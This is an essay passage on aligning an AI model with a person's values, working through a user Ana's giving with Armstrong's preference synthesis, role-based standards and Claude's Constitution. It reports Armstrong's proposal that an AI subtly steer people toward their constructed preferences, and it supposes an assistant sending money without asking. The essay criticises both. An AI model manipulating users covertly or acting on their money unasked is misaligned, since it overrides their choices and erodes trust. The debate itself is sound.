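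He starts with the comparisons people make in their own heads, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor", and weights each by its strength. The AI could discover these comparisons by asking short questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. It would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, and a magic pill might count as one. It would then generalise the comparisons, put them on a common scale and add them up. A wish about one's own preferences raises or lowers the weights of other preferences.

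Suppose Ana's attachment to her money has a weight of 49, her concern for the poor has a weight of 1, and the assistant divides her income in proportion. The poor get 2%. If her wish to be more generous multiplies the weight on the poor by 5, they get 5/54 of her income, which is about 9.3%, or $4,630. For them to get 20%, her wish would have to multiply that weight by 12.25.

This compromise is attractive because Ana's second-order desire counts for something without cancelling everything it conflicts with, whereas the removal test gives her reluctance no weight. But nobody knows how to measure the multiplier. Armstrong accepts that there are many ways to carry out the synthesis and hopes they will all at least avoid disasters. That may be good enough for the future of humanity, but in Ana's case the choice between multiplying by 5 and by 12.25 makes a difference of more than $5,000 a year.

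Armstrong says he wants to construct a person's preferences, not learn them, which fits the creating view. He suggests that once we are confident the result is safe, we might want the AI to steer people towards it subtly, because they would rebel if a machine told them what their true preferences were. A reader objected that people who discovered the steering would rebel even more and trust the AI less. The steering would also be the kind of hidden influence that the limits discussed above are designed to prevent.

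### Following the person, or following a role

Another policy is to offer people better ways to change and be guided by what they then do. Ana's assistant would offer her the plan for giving away part of her pay rises, and then be guided by how she acted. It wouldn't have to decide beforehand whether her ideal or her reluctance reflected her true values.

The assistant still chooses which plans to show Ana and when, so it could steer her towards whichever version of herself is easiest to serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a design that might help, though it concerns users who switch between tasks. The AI ranks ways of doing each task but does not rank one series of tasks against another, so it has no reason to push the user towards easier ones. Likewise, Ana's assistant could rank ways of serving her if she gives 2% and ways of serving her if she gives 20%, but never compare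 the two. Nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

The same paper goes further and rejects preferences as the target. An AI that does a particular job should meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should meet the standards for a good assistant. Training methods already do something like this. When people judge a chat assistant's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they usually apply a standard the company gave them rather than report what they want for themselves.

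On this account, a good assistant is open about its uncertainty, both about a person's values and about hard choices. It helps her make informed choices, lets her values grow without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. So it fairly clearly shouldn't send the $9,000 without asking Ana, just as a good accountant wouldn't, even if he were convinced that she truly valued giving 20%. He might mention at their yearly meeting that she had once talked of giving more.

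The answer is useful because it doesn't depend on what Ana's true values are. But people disagree about what makes a good assistant. Some would want the accountant to raise the subject every month, and others would think it none of his business. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* leaves the standard for society to settle. For now, companies write their own standards. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 edition) "the final authority on our vision for Claude". It aims to make Claude's training consistent with the document, but admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals in it. So the constitution is better evidence of what Anthropic intends than of what Claude would do with Ana's accounts.

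When Claude falls short of the document, Anthropic uses its own stated ideals as the standard for correcting it. This looks similar to how the revealing view treats Ana's 2%, except that the revealing view also claims Ana held her ideals all along. A company can set ideals for a product it trains without showing that the product already held them.
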